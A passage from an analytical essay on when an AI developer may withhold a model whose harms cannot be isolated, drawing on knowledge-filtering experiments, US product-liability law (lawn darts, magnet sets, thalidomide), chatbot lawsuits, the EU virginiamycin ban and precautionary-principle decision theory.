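O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on scientific facts because such facts are precise and come from a small share of the training documents. Skill at finding software flaws is not confined to a small share of documents. To find a flaw, a model has to work out what a program does and where that differs from what its author intended, and programmers need the same skill to fix ordinary bugs. A developer could delete every text on hacking, and the model would still get better at finding flaws whenever it got better at programming.

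While training Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cybersecurity abilities, according to ITPro. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi summarised the result as a model with cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6 but more capable overall.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that the company deliberately kept cyber tasks out of that model's training, as it had with an earlier model, but that Opus 5 still improved substantially at them because it became more capable in general. Opus 5 came close to Claude Mythos 5, a model with much stronger cyber abilities overall, at finding flaws. It remained far behind at exploiting them, which means turning a flaw into a working attack.

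That gap is the best evidence that part of the ability can be separated. Epoch AI, a research group, likewise warns against conflating finding flaws with exploiting them. Opus 5 was still a strong programmer, and it beat every other model on Frontier-Bench, a test that includes difficult software engineering tasks. But there is no otherwise identical version of Opus 5 that was trained on cyber tasks, so nobody can tell how much of the gap came from leaving them out. Anthropic evidently didn't consider the gap sufficient, because it also put classifiers on the model to block requests for exploits.

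It is also still unclear how much removing cyber ability would reduce a model's usefulness to programmers. Jin and colleagues removed cybersecurity knowledge with a loss of only 0.9 to 2.4 points in general knowledge, but their tests of general ability covered knowledge, common sense, school maths and following instructions, not programming. They also used multiple-choice questions to test the dangerous subject, and a model can fail a quiz about attack techniques and still spot a flaw in code.

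### What this implies for premise 2

For detailed knowledge of pathogens, premise 2 looks mostly false. The developer can remove much of that knowledge while lowering the model's scores by only a few points, mainly in neighbouring subjects, and can keep a full version for laboratories. The main doubt is whether this holds for the largest models, which may be better at working out missing facts or using a paper the user supplies. Outsiders can't easily check this. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering their training data for harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they had removed or how well it had worked.

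In cybersecurity, the premise that a model's harms cannot be isolated is close to true for finding flaws and doubtful for exploiting them. A public model that finds flaws but is poor at exploiting them would still help defenders, who mostly need to know what to repair. It would also help attackers who can exploit the flaws themselves, so some of the harm would remain.

Premise 2 is strongest for phishing and propaganda, where there is no subject to delete.

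Filtering also does little to change a model's tendencies, such as flattery or recklessness. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other projects that filtered toxic and other harmful text out of the training data. Even after safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. They suspect that tendencies, unlike facts, don't depend on a few specific documents. A developer who wants a less flattering chatbot or a less reckless agent therefore has to change how the model behaves, and the experiments on removing knowledge give little idea of the drawbacks of doing so.

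## Lawn darts, magnets and thalidomide in product safety law

Ordinary products can also be dangerous because of the feature people buy them for. In the United States, a person hurt by such a product can sue the maker, and a regulator can restrict or stop its sale in advance. If nobody can design the danger out, that usually helps the maker in a lawsuit, but it is also one of the conditions for a regulator to ban the product.

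### Lawsuits over a dangerous design

Many American courts judge a dangerous design by some version of the risk-utility test. The best-known version comes from John Wade, a law professor, who in 1973 proposed weighing seven factors:

1. how useful the product is to its user and to the public
2. how likely it is to injure someone, and how badly
3. whether a safer product would meet the same need
4. whether the maker could remove the danger without making the product less useful or too expensive
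5. whether users can avoid the danger by taking care
6. whether users are likely to know of the danger, from common knowledge or from a warning
7. whether the maker can spread the cost of injuries through its prices or insurance

The fourth factor is close to premise 2 of the argument for refusal. For Wade it was one consideration among several, but in many states it now largely decides the case, partly because of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998). This is a summary of court-made law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Courts don't have to follow a Restatement, but they often do. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Someone who lost a finger to a table saw might show that a blade guard would have cost little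 and left the saw able to cut, but someone who cut a finger on a kitchen knife has no similar alternative to point to.

New Jersey courts tell juries that the maker has a complete defence if it proves that no feasible alternative would have prevented the harm "without substantially impairing" the product's function.

In a design lawsuit, then, the developer of an AI model would argue for premise 2, and the injured person would try to show that the harm was separable. The injured person might succeed if the harm came from detailed knowledge of pathogens, since the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained closely resemble a reasonable alternative design. It is hard to think of such a design for phishing emails.

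The main reason for this leniency is that, without an alternative for comparison, a jury would have to decide whether a whole category of product should be on sale. Under the Restatement, courts should generally leave that decision about products like alcohol and guns to legislatures and agencies. New Jersey's highest court had taken a different view in 1983, in a case about a man who dived into a shallow above-ground pool. It held that a jury could find the pool defective even if nobody could have built a safer one.

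The state legislature soon narrowed that ruling. An injured person in New Jersey can now overcome the lack of an alternative only if the product is what the New Jersey Courts call "egregiously unsafe", has little or no usefulness, and either carries a risk that ordinary users wouldn't know about or threatens serious injury to other people. A general-purpose model might well threaten other people, but it is clearly useful.

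Drugs raise the same problem more often than household goods do. Comment k to section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) covers "unavoidably unsafe" products, which nobody yet knows how to make safe for their ordinary use. Its main example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which could cause serious injury but was worth giving because untreated rabies kills. Under comment k, such a product is not defective if the maker prepares it properly and gives adequate directions and warnings. California's highest court applied this protection to all prescription drugs in 1988. Most other states decide drug by drug whether the benefit justifies the protection.

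A warning helps if the person at risk can read it and decide whether to accept the risk. That works for a patient offered a vaccine, but not for someone who receives a phishing email written with a model they have never used.

### Lawn darts: from labels to a ban

The Consumer Product Safety Commission, the US agency responsible for household goods, can ban a product under section 2057 of title 15 of the U.S. Code only if it finds that the product presents an unreasonable risk of injury and that "no feasible consumer product safety standard" would adequately protect the public. A standard is a requirement about how a product performs or what warnings it carries. The Commission must also find that the benefits of a ban bear a reasonable relationship to its costs and that no less burdensome rule would be enough.

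These conditions are close to a legal version of the argument for refusal, with premise 3 changed so that the harm must outweigh the benefit.

Lawn darts met the conditions. Players threw these foot-long darts into the air so that the metal tip stuck in the ground near a target. A dart needed weight and a narrow shaft to stick, and these also let it pierce a child's skull.

In 1970, federal regulators banned lawn darts as toys but exempted darts that sellers labelled for adults and kept out of toy shops. But according to The Hustle's *Why it's (thankfully) hard to buy lawn darts*, many makers sold the darts without the warning, and a survey of shops found that one in three displayed them next to games for children. Over eight years, lawn darts sent about 6,100 people to emergency rooms, 81% of them aged 15 or under. After a dart killed his daughter, David Snow campaigned for a full ban.

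Lawn darts caused about 670 emergency-room injuries a year, according to the ban's official findings, which the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2016) reprints in its regulations. More than half involved the head, face, eye or ear, and about 25 people a year were hospitalized. At least three children, aged 4, 7 and 13, had died since 1970. In 25 injury reports that identified who was using the darts, the users were children.

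The Consumer Product Safety Commission tried milder measures before banning lawn darts. It had already asked the industry to change its labelling and marketing, and in October 1987 it announced that it might either require those changes or ban the darts (*CPSC Votes Lawn Dart Ban*, 1988). It then concluded that voluntary agreements weren't working. It also caught two major retailers breaking the existing rules (*CPSC Votes Final Ban On Lawn Darts*, 1988). The ban took effect on 19 December 1988.

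The Commission rejected stricter labels and sales limits because it expected many children to go on using the darts anyway. It considered a performance standard that would separate dangerous darts from safe ones, but found this infeasible. It also gave little weight to what people would lose under a ban, because they could get the same enjoyment from other games.

The risk from any one dart was small. With annual sales of 1 to 1.5 million, there was roughly one emergency-room injury for every 1,500 to 2,200 units sold, and some of the injuries must have come from darts sold in earlier years. A low rate of injury was enough for a ban because the product was easy to replace. A general-purpose model is much harder to replace, so the same rate of harm wouldn't justify the same decision.

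The ban could not remove every lawn dart from circulation. Some were still in garages and second-hand shops, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission later repeated its warning after one pierced the skull of a seven-year-old boy in Indiana. *Banned Lawn Darts Recalled Again* reports that a British company sold nearly 20,000 more through its website between 2004 and 2020. Regulators would have similar trouble removing every copy of a model whose weights had been openly released.

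### Magnet sets: a rule that failed and came back

Small magnet sets are a better comparison because adults had real uses for them. A typical set contained 100 to 200 magnetic balls, each about five millimetres wide, which people arranged into shapes. If a child swallows two of them, they can clamp a piece of intestine between them, and the tissue may die or tear. In *Zen Magnets, LLC v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, Judge Ebel (2016) noted that the magnets' strength was part of their appeal as well as the source of the danger. They were around ten times as strong as the limit for magnets of that size in children's toys.

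Sellers first relied on age labels. The toy limit covered products for children under 14, so a company could sell the same magnets to adults as desk toys. From 2011 the Commission pressed sellers to fix their labels and marketing, but reports of injured children continued. In 2012 it persuaded ten of the thirteen leading distributors to stop selling the sets. Sales totalled 2.7 million sets from 2009 to 2012, then fell below 25,000 a year.

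An age label works only if buyers keep the product from children and older users handle it sensibly. Neither was a safe assumption for magnets. Teenagers accidentally swallowed them while using them to imitate tongue or lip piercings, or while pulling them apart with their teeth.

In 2014 the Commission extended the limits on magnet size and strength to sets for adults. The rule was formally a standard and not a ban, because companies could still sell weaker or larger magnets. Zen Magnets, the last remaining seller covered by the rule, argued that it amounted to a ban. The federal appeals court struck down the rule on other grounds in November 2016 without deciding that question.

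Ebel found that the Commission had relied on injuries from before the 2012 crackdown without explaining why the later decline didn't matter. The Commission expected the rule to prevent about 900 injuries a year, but of the 86 hospital reports behind that estimate, only nine definitely involved magnet sets and the other 77 "possibly" did. The Commission had also failed to examine what teachers and researchers would lose, although some had written in saying they used the magnets to explain protein structure or geometry. One of the three judges dissented and, according to Christophi, considered the evidence of an unreasonable risk sufficient.

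This is a demanding standard of proof for premise 1. The court held that "mere possibility" was not enough, so an agency working under this statute could hardly have justified a rule just because AI developers could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons.

Estimates in the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard for Magnets* (2022) show what happened before, during and after the first rule:

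| Years | Restrictions on sets for adults | Estimated emergency-room visits for swallowed magnets, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2013 | Age labels, then agreements to stop sales from 2012 | 2,300 |
| 2014–2016 | Rule announced in 2014, in force from April 2015 until the 2016 ruling | 1,300 |
| 2017–2021 | No special rule on their size or strength | 2,400 |

The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *New Safety Standard for Small Powerful Magnets Will Save Kids* blames the judges for the later rise in injuries and calls it an "avoidable tragedy". The timing supports this, but the figures don't isolate the effect of the rule. The middle period began more than a year before the rule took effect, after most large distributors had left the market. Also, about three-quarters of the estimated cases from 2010 to 2021 involved magnets the Commission could not identify. Even so, injuries fell when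 strong magnets were hard to buy and rose when they returned to the market, which is better evidence for restricting sales than for relying on labels.

The injuries were often serious. The Commission cites a study of 596 young patients treated at 25 children's hospitals between 2017 and 2019, nearly all for swallowing magnets. More than half needed a hospital stay, and 46% needed a procedure to remove the magnets or treat the damage.

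In 2022 the Commission issued a second rule, which requires loose magnets in products for amusement or jewellery to be either too large to swallow or below the strength limit. It exempts magnets sold solely to educators, researchers, professionals or industrial users for their work. A physics teacher can therefore still get strong magnets from a supplier that sells only to such users, but a shop can't sell them to the public as a desk toy. This simple form of tiered access addresses one of the objections that defeated the first rule.

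Industry groups challenged the new rule too, but the same court upheld it. Judge Moritz (2025), in *Magnetsafety.org v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, accepted the Commission's comparison of costs and benefits. The Commission estimated the annual harm at $51.8 million, counting only injuries it could clearly link to the products. It put the rule's cost to buyers and sellers at $2 million to $35 million, depending on how much people valued the magnets. The court didn't require perfect data this time, partly because the Commission had acknowledged the gaps and left the unidentified magnets out of its main calculation.

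A regulator would find this calculation much harder for an AI model. Most magnet sets cost less than $20 and people had other desk toys, so even a generous estimate of the enjoyment lost to a ban was modest. General-purpose models have far more users and uses, so people would lose far more if one were banned. The harm is also harder to count, because hospitals don't record whether a patient's attacker had help from a chatbot.

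### Drugs too dangerous for general sale

Thalidomide is the best-known product to return to the market while still dangerous. The West German company Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. The drug caused severe malformations, often of the arms and legs, in more than 10,000 babies before the company withdrew it in 1961. The molecule has two mirror-image forms, and some researchers suspected that only one of them harmed the embryo. Selling only the other form wouldn't prevent the harm, because the body converts each into the other.

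Doctors later found that thalidomide worked against a painful complication of leprosy. In July 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it for that use, on condition that the manufacturer, Celgene, tightly controlled its distribution. Doctors, pharmacies and patients had to register. A woman who could become pregnant had to have a negative pregnancy test before starting, keep taking tests and use two forms of contraception. Men had to use condoms, because the drug can enter semen. Pharmacies could supply no more than four weeks' treatment at a time.

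*Thalidomide Use in the US* (Uhl et al., 2006) reported about 124,000 registered patients in roughly the first six years, including about 6,000 women who could become pregnant, and very few confirmed pregnancies. *Thalidomide, a Current Teratogen in South America* (Castilla et al., 1996) had identified 34 children with thalidomide malformations born after 1965 in South America, where controls were looser. The two counts aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that knowing about the danger was not enough to prevent harm.

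Isotretinoin has been harder to control. It treats severe acne but causes birth defects, and many of its users are young women. Since 2006 the FDA has required a programme called iPLEDGE, which registers every patient, including men, and makes women who could become pregnant take monthly pregnancy tests. *The Impact of the iPLEDGE Program on Isotretinoin Fetal Exposure* (Shin et al., 2011) compared iPLEDGE with the looser programme it replaced in a large American health system. The rate of exposed pregnancies fell only from 3.11 to 2.67 per 1,000 courses of treatment, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

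Nationally, pregnancies reported to the FDA peaked at 768 in 2006 and ran between 218 and 310 a year from 2011 to 2017, according to Tkachenko and colleagues (2019). Better reporting may explain some of the peak, since iPLEDGE began that year. Still, registration and testing did not bring the number close to zero, because a patient who passes the vetting can become pregnant over the next month.

American courts have a separate design test for prescription drugs, in section 6(c) of the Third Restatement. A drug is defective in design only if reasonable doctors, knowing its risks and benefits, would not prescribe it for "any class of patients". Thalidomide passes because they would prescribe it for leprosy, even though none would now prescribe it for morning sickness. The law relies on doctors and warnings to keep the drug from patients who should not take it.

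Some courts think this test protects manufacturers too much. In 2000, Nebraska's highest court rejected it in *Freeman v. Hoffman-La Roche*, a case brought by a woman who had taken isotretinoin. The court objected that a drug for a cosmetic problem could pass the test as easily as one for a deadly disease, so long as it suited some group of patients. It preferred to apply comment k case by case.

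Controlled distribution can also keep a drug from people who need it. Clozapine helps some people with schizophrenia when other drugs have failed, but in rare cases it causes a dangerous loss of white blood cells. For decades, American patients had to get regular blood tests, and under the FDA's programme a missing result could stop a pharmacy from supplying the drug. In November 2024 the agency's outside advisers voted 14 to 1 that the main requirements were not necessary for safe use. The FDA stopped enforcing them in February 2025 and formally ended the programme that June.

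The danger remains, and the FDA still recommends the blood tests. But the agency decided that doctors could manage the risk without the programme, and that ending it would improve access. This is a warning against treating vetting as a harmless compromise, because the people it excludes by mistake may be the ones who would have gained most.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Applied to AI models, the reasoning of section 6(c) wouldn't justify a general release, because the test assumes that a doctor decides who gets the drug. A doctor examines the patient, asks about other medicines and can lose a licence for prescribing recklessly. Usually nobody in that position screens the people who sign up for a chatbot. A developer might still argue that its model's design is acceptable because almost any model would help some class of users, but that could only justify giving the model to those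 users.

Drugs also have listed uses. The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions after trials, so it can weigh a definite benefit against the risks. Doctors can prescribe the drug for other conditions, but the list is still a starting point. The developer of a general-purpose model has no such list, and much of the model's value lies in uses that nobody planned.

High-risk users are also easier to identify for a drug than for a general-purpose AI model. A pregnancy test identifies the main danger with thalidomide quite well, but no test reliably identifies users who will commit crimes or become lonelier from talking to a warm chatbot. A patient can give a friend only a few weeks' supply of thalidomide, while one misused account on a powerful model could help someone attack many organisations.

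AI developers that host their own models have one advantage over drug companies, because they can see how people use their product. Celgene could not see who swallowed a capsule after it left the pharmacy.

### Whether a model is a product

The American design tests apply only if the thing that caused the injury is a product. Courts have long treated a book as a product if its binding injures someone, but not if a reader is hurt by acting on its ideas. A chatbot is hard to classify because a company designs it, but users receive mostly words.

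The leading decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a federal court in Florida issued in May 2025. A mother had sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had allegedly become obsessed with its characters. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains that the company asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that software is not a tangible good. The court refused and treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas the characters expressed.

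The distinction between design and content matters when a model's harms cannot be isolated. A chatbot's warmth looks like a design choice, so a lonely user's family might have a product claim. If a criminal misuses accurate information from a model, the claim is closer to one about content. Design and content are hard to separate, however, because a developer shapes the content by designing the model. The sexual conversations in the Garcia case were content, but according to the mother, the app gave users no way to exclude them.

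The *Garcia* ruling came early in the case, when the court assumed that the mother's allegations were true and did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the death. The National Law Review notes that the court refused an early appeal in July 2025 and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the decision. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) groups the ruling with earlier ones on social media, in which courts looked at how a platform's features worked instead of treating all software alike. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warns that early wins may give false hope about how such lawsuits will end.

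Later cases have not settled the matter. In April 2026 a federal judge in California let a suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths go ahead, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The judge was deciding whether to wait for related cases in state court, not whether ChatGPT is a product. Families are also suing OpenAI in San Francisco, where the parents in *Raine v. OpenAI* filed their case. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes the hearings there as a test of whether the law can hold the company responsible.

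OpenAI and Google still dispute that their chatbots are products. In the California cases, OpenAI called ChatGPT a "software based service", which could decide the product claims if a court agreed, according to the National Law Review. Google argued in May 2026 that chatbots' changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). In October, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI argued ChatGPT can't be a product and that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information. Even if the companies win on this point, injured people can still claim negligence, but they would have to show that the developer failed to take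 reasonable care.

The European Union has settled most of this by legislation. Its Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly defines software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet, and its introduction names AI developers as manufacturers. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist's open-weight model might be exempt, while a company's paid chatbot would not be.

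The directive doesn't require an injured person to show a reasonable alternative design. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, taking into account its foreseeable uses and any ability to keep learning after release. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the injured person shows that it is likely. The developer can then try to rebut the presumption. So proving that a harm is inseparable would not automatically protect a European developer from liability, although it can protect a manufacturer in New Jersey.

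Compensation covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data. Information itself still doesn't count as a product, so European courts may find it as hard as the court in *Garcia* did to separate a chatbot's design from its words. Only individuals can claim, so a family could seek compensation for psychological harm from a chatbot, but a company that criminals attacked with a model's help would have to rely on other laws.

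## The precautionary principle and the EU ban on virginiamycin

The American court that struck down the first magnet rule wanted solid evidence of injuries, which usually exists only after people have used a product for years. The precautionary principle applies earlier, when there are signs of serious harm but no proof. It grew out of German environmental law in the 1970s, and according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) it still has no universally accepted definition.

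### Three versions of the principle

The best-known mild version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments agreed on at a UN conference in 1992. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage to the environment should not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They can still decline to act because the damage would be minor or the remedy too expensive.

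The *Wingspread Statement*, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists wrote in Wisconsin in 1998, is much stronger. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science hasn't fully established cause and effect. It doesn't require the threat to be serious or the precautions to be cost-effective. It also puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent, such as a company that wants to sell a product.

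That last change would matter most to an AI developer. Under the Rio version, critics of a release would have to point to evidence of a serious threat, whereas Wingspread would require the developer to show that the model was safe. Developers have no established way to check before release that a model's risk is acceptable, so a strict reading of Wingspread would block almost every general release.

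The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) takes a middle position. The Commission, which is the EU's executive, wanted officials to start with as complete a scientific evaluation as possible. Politicians would then decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. They could decide to do nothing, fund research, warn the public or restrict the product. Any restriction had to meet several conditions:

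- **Proportionality.** It should not aim at zero risk, and officials should consider milder measures that would protect people equally well. A total ban is sometimes excessive and sometimes the only possible response.
- **Consistency.** It should resemble existing measures against similar risks that scientists understand better. If the EU tolerates a known risk of a certain size, for example, it shouldn't ban a new product over a suspected risk of the same size.
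- **Costs and benefits.** Officials should compare acting with not acting, in both the short and the long term. They should include effects other than money and give health more weight than economic interests.
- **Review.** They should re-examine the restriction as research progresses.

Restrictions also had to avoid arbitrary discrimination, for instance against foreign products. The European Commission noted that makers of drugs, pesticides and food additives already needed approval before selling them. For other products, it was willing to shift the burden of proof to the producer case by case, but not as a general rule.

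### Virginiamycin: a ban without proof

Farmers used to give healthy animals low doses of antibiotics because the animals then grew faster on less food. One was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made. The worry was that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to it and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people. Doctors might then be unable to rely on related antibiotics called streptogramins. Farmers couldn't get the extra growth without exposing the animals' bacteria to the drug.

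In December 1998 the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics from animal feed but left four others on the market. Pfizer challenged the ban in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council*, and in September 2002 the Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld it.

Segnana (2002) explains in *The Precautionary Principle* that the evidence was incomplete. A Danish veterinary laboratory had warned that virginiamycin could produce resistant bacteria and that the resistance could spread to people. A later study on live rats gave new evidence of such a transfer. But Danish doctors weren't yet using streptogramins to treat people, so the laboratory acknowledged in its report that there was no acute threat. When the Council imposed the ban, nobody had proved a link between these feed additives and resistance in humans, according to the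 court's summary in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002).

The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised that the Danish data didn't justify a ban. It thought a full assessment would need figures on how much resistance passed from livestock to people. When asked about the rat study, it replied only that the study added nothing new.

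The court still let the Council go against this advice. It held that authorities don't need conclusive evidence that a risk is real or of how serious it is, but they can't act on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". They must first have independent experts, working openly, assess the risk as thoroughly as the data allow. If they depart from the experts' opinion, their reasons must be of a scientific standard "at least commensurate" with that of the opinion. Judges then look only for manifest errors, because politicians are responsible for deciding how much risk a society should accept.

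Pfizer argued that doctors in Denmark had treated the relevant infections successfully, that new antibiotics could replace any that stopped working, and that resistant bacteria infected only people with weak immune systems. The court answered that resistance had appeared worldwide, that doctors need several antibiotics to choose from, and that protecting very vulnerable patients is a legitimate aim. It also called resistance "a virtually irreversible phenomenon". If the Council had waited for patients to suffer, it might have acted too late to preserve the drugs.

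On the same day, the court upheld the ban on another antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, although the committee had given no opinion on that drug. The Council had relied on research into related drugs to exclude "dual-use" antibiotics (here, drugs that both farmers and doctors used) as a class.

The American and European courts both rejected speculation, but the European judges required much less evidence. They accepted a ban without figures on how often resistance reached people, whereas the American judges examined the injury estimates almost case by case.

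The closest parallel in AI is the admission by several developers in 2025 that they could not rule out their models helping novices make biological weapons. On similar reasoning, the court's president refused in 1999 to suspend the virginiamycin ban while the case was pending, because nobody could rule out the transfer of resistance and the consequences would be very serious, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union. The final judgment required more than an inability to rule out harm. A trial in which novices did better at laboratory tasks with a model than without it would probably be enough, because it would be indirect evidence of the same general kind as the rat study. The argument from irreversibility would also apply to published weights.

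The parallel is weaker in two respects. Under the ban, farmers' animals grew somewhat less, but farmers could still use four other additives, while withholding a general-purpose model would prevent far more uses. The EU institutions also had advice from a committee that didn't sell antibiotics. An AI developer usually assesses its own model and then decides whether to sell it, which would not meet the court's requirement of independence.

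### Whether precaution forbids every option

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong version of the principle gives no guidance, because in the cases that matter every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment. A rule against creating risks therefore forbids both regulation and inaction. For example, releasing a model that finds software flaws may help criminals break into a hospital's computers, but withholding it may leave the hospital unaware of a flaw that criminals later discover by other means.

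Sunstein thinks the principle seems useful only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, so they notice the harm a new product might do and neglect the benefits they would miss without it. They also worry more about dangers that come easily to mind. A person who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice may end up in the news, but someone whose illness an unreleased chatbot would have recognised never finds out what they missed. Sunstein still accepts that it can make sense to spend a lot to guard against a small chance of disaster.

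Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that shifting the burden of proof means making companies research the dangers of their products before anyone gets hurt, not demanding zero risk or ignoring trade-offs. That is a good answer to Sunstein on who should do the research, but somebody still has to decide what to do if the results are inconclusive.

### Release, delay and refusal in numbers

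Suppose a developer has a model that is very good at finding software flaws, and nobody knows how much it would help criminals. A rival will have a similar model in a year. The developer can release its own model now, wait six months while helping software makers fix the worst flaws, or never release it. The table gives invented gains and losses in billions of dollars.

| Choice | If criminals gain little | If criminals gain a lot | Expected value at a 1% chance that they gain a lot | Expected value at a 5% chance |
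|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | +10 | −100 | +8.9 | +4.5 |
| Delay six months | +8 | −20 | +7.7 | +6.6 |
| Refuse | 0 | −30 | −0.3 | −1.5 |

If the model would have done little harm, delay costs users $2 billion in lost benefits and refusal costs them the full $10 billion. Refusal also doesn't prevent all the damage in the bad case, because criminals get the rival's model while most of the flaws remain.

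The expected value of a choice is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. At a 5% chance of the bad case, releasing now has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. Release has the higher expected value at 1% and delay has the higher at 5%, with the two equal at about 2.4%. A developer could hardly estimate the chance of a new kind of misuse that precisely.

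Worst-case reasoning, which philosophers call maximin, means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, whatever the probabilities. Here that option is delay, whose worst outcome is −20. If there were no rival, refusal would cause no loss in the bad case. It would then be the maximin choice even if the chance of the bad case were one in a million, whereas it would have the highest expected value only if that chance were above about 29%.

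The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would restrict worst-case reasoning because it can be so extreme. In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), he builds on John Rawls's conditions for maximin. Decision-makers should use worst-case reasoning only if they have no reliable probabilities, care little about the gains they might give up, and face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. The threat must also be realistic.

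The developer in the example may well meet the condition about probabilities, and a loss of $100 billion might be unacceptable. The condition about gains is the hardest to meet, because a general-purpose model, unlike lawn darts, is hard to replace. So Gardiner's version mainly supports withholding models whose benefits people can get elsewhere, or a single dangerous ability that few people need. *There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, questions whether any one rule describes what careful people do, and offers a handful of practices from navigation instead.

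Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, answers Sunstein more directly in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He argues that a precaution must be proportionate, which requires consistency and efficiency. A precaution is consistent if the rule used to justify it doesn't also forbid it, and efficient if it is the least costly of the consistent precautions.

Suppose the rule for choosing among the options in the table is to avoid any realistic chance of losing $25 billion or more. It forbids both release and refusal, so only delay remains. If the limit were $10 billion, the rule would forbid all three options, which is the paralysis Sunstein describes. Steel's requirement would exclude the rule with the $10 billion limit as a guide to this decision. The principle can give guidance, but the answer depends heavily on where somebody sets the limit and whether they count the harm of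 withholding the model.

Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, distinguishes two reasons to give the worst case extra weight. One is that nobody knows the probabilities, so it is wise to assume unfavourable ones. The other is that bad outcomes deserve more weight even when the probabilities are known. Buchak argues that the second is the better foundation for the precautionary principle, and it also allows giving the worst case more weight without ignoring everything else. The difference matters for AI because forecasts may improve. If the chance of disaster were known to be exactly 1%, only the second reason for caution would remain.

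### Precaution or resilience for AI

AI developers already practise a mild form of precaution. In 2025, several of them added extra safeguards against biological weapons without waiting for proof, which fits the Rio version of the principle. Under the Wingspread version, they would have had to show that the safeguards were adequate before releasing their models. Johns Hopkins University suggested that the US government prepare export controls without yet imposing them. This is consistent with the Commission's approach, which allows responses short of a ban.

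Other researchers would put less emphasis on withholding models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that drastic measures against a future superintelligence could make matters worse if AI turned out to resemble earlier technologies. Their argument is close to Sunstein's point that precautions create risks of their own.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) offer an alternative to relying on restrictions, though they do not discuss the precautionary principle by name. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think society needs defences that work even when people have access to dangerous abilities. They call resilience, roughly the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected of these defences and want it to become central. For example,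 a hospital that repairs its software quickly and keeps offline copies of its records is safer whichever model an attacker uses.

Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself. They give the example of resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

If they are right that capable models will stay widely available, refusing one release mostly gives people time to prepare, and the value of refusing depends on how they use it. In the table, the loss after refusal is $30 billion because most of the flaws remain when the rival's model arrives. If hospitals and software makers had used the year to repair them, the loss might be much smaller. Resilience measures also largely avoid Sunstein's objection, since faster repairs and better backups are useful even if the feared attack never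 comes.

But a developer can't justify a release today by pointing to defences that nobody has built yet. A software company may be able to repair a flaw within days, while developing, testing and distributing a vaccine against a new pathogen takes months at best. The case for withholding a dangerous ability is therefore stronger in biology than in cybersecurity.

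## GPT-2 and gpt-oss: staged release and open weights

OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 and those of gpt-oss in 2025, and each time it first tried to find out how much harm the release might do. It published weaker versions of GPT-2 before the full model and watched how people used them. Before publishing the finished gpt-oss models all at once, it trained a private copy to be as dangerous as possible.

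### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

GPT-2 continues a text by predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on eight million web pages, and the largest version had 1.5 billion weights, which is tiny by today's standards. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced the model on 14 February 2019 and said the company was withholding the full version because it worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing emails. However, the model often needed a few tries to produce a good passage, and it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

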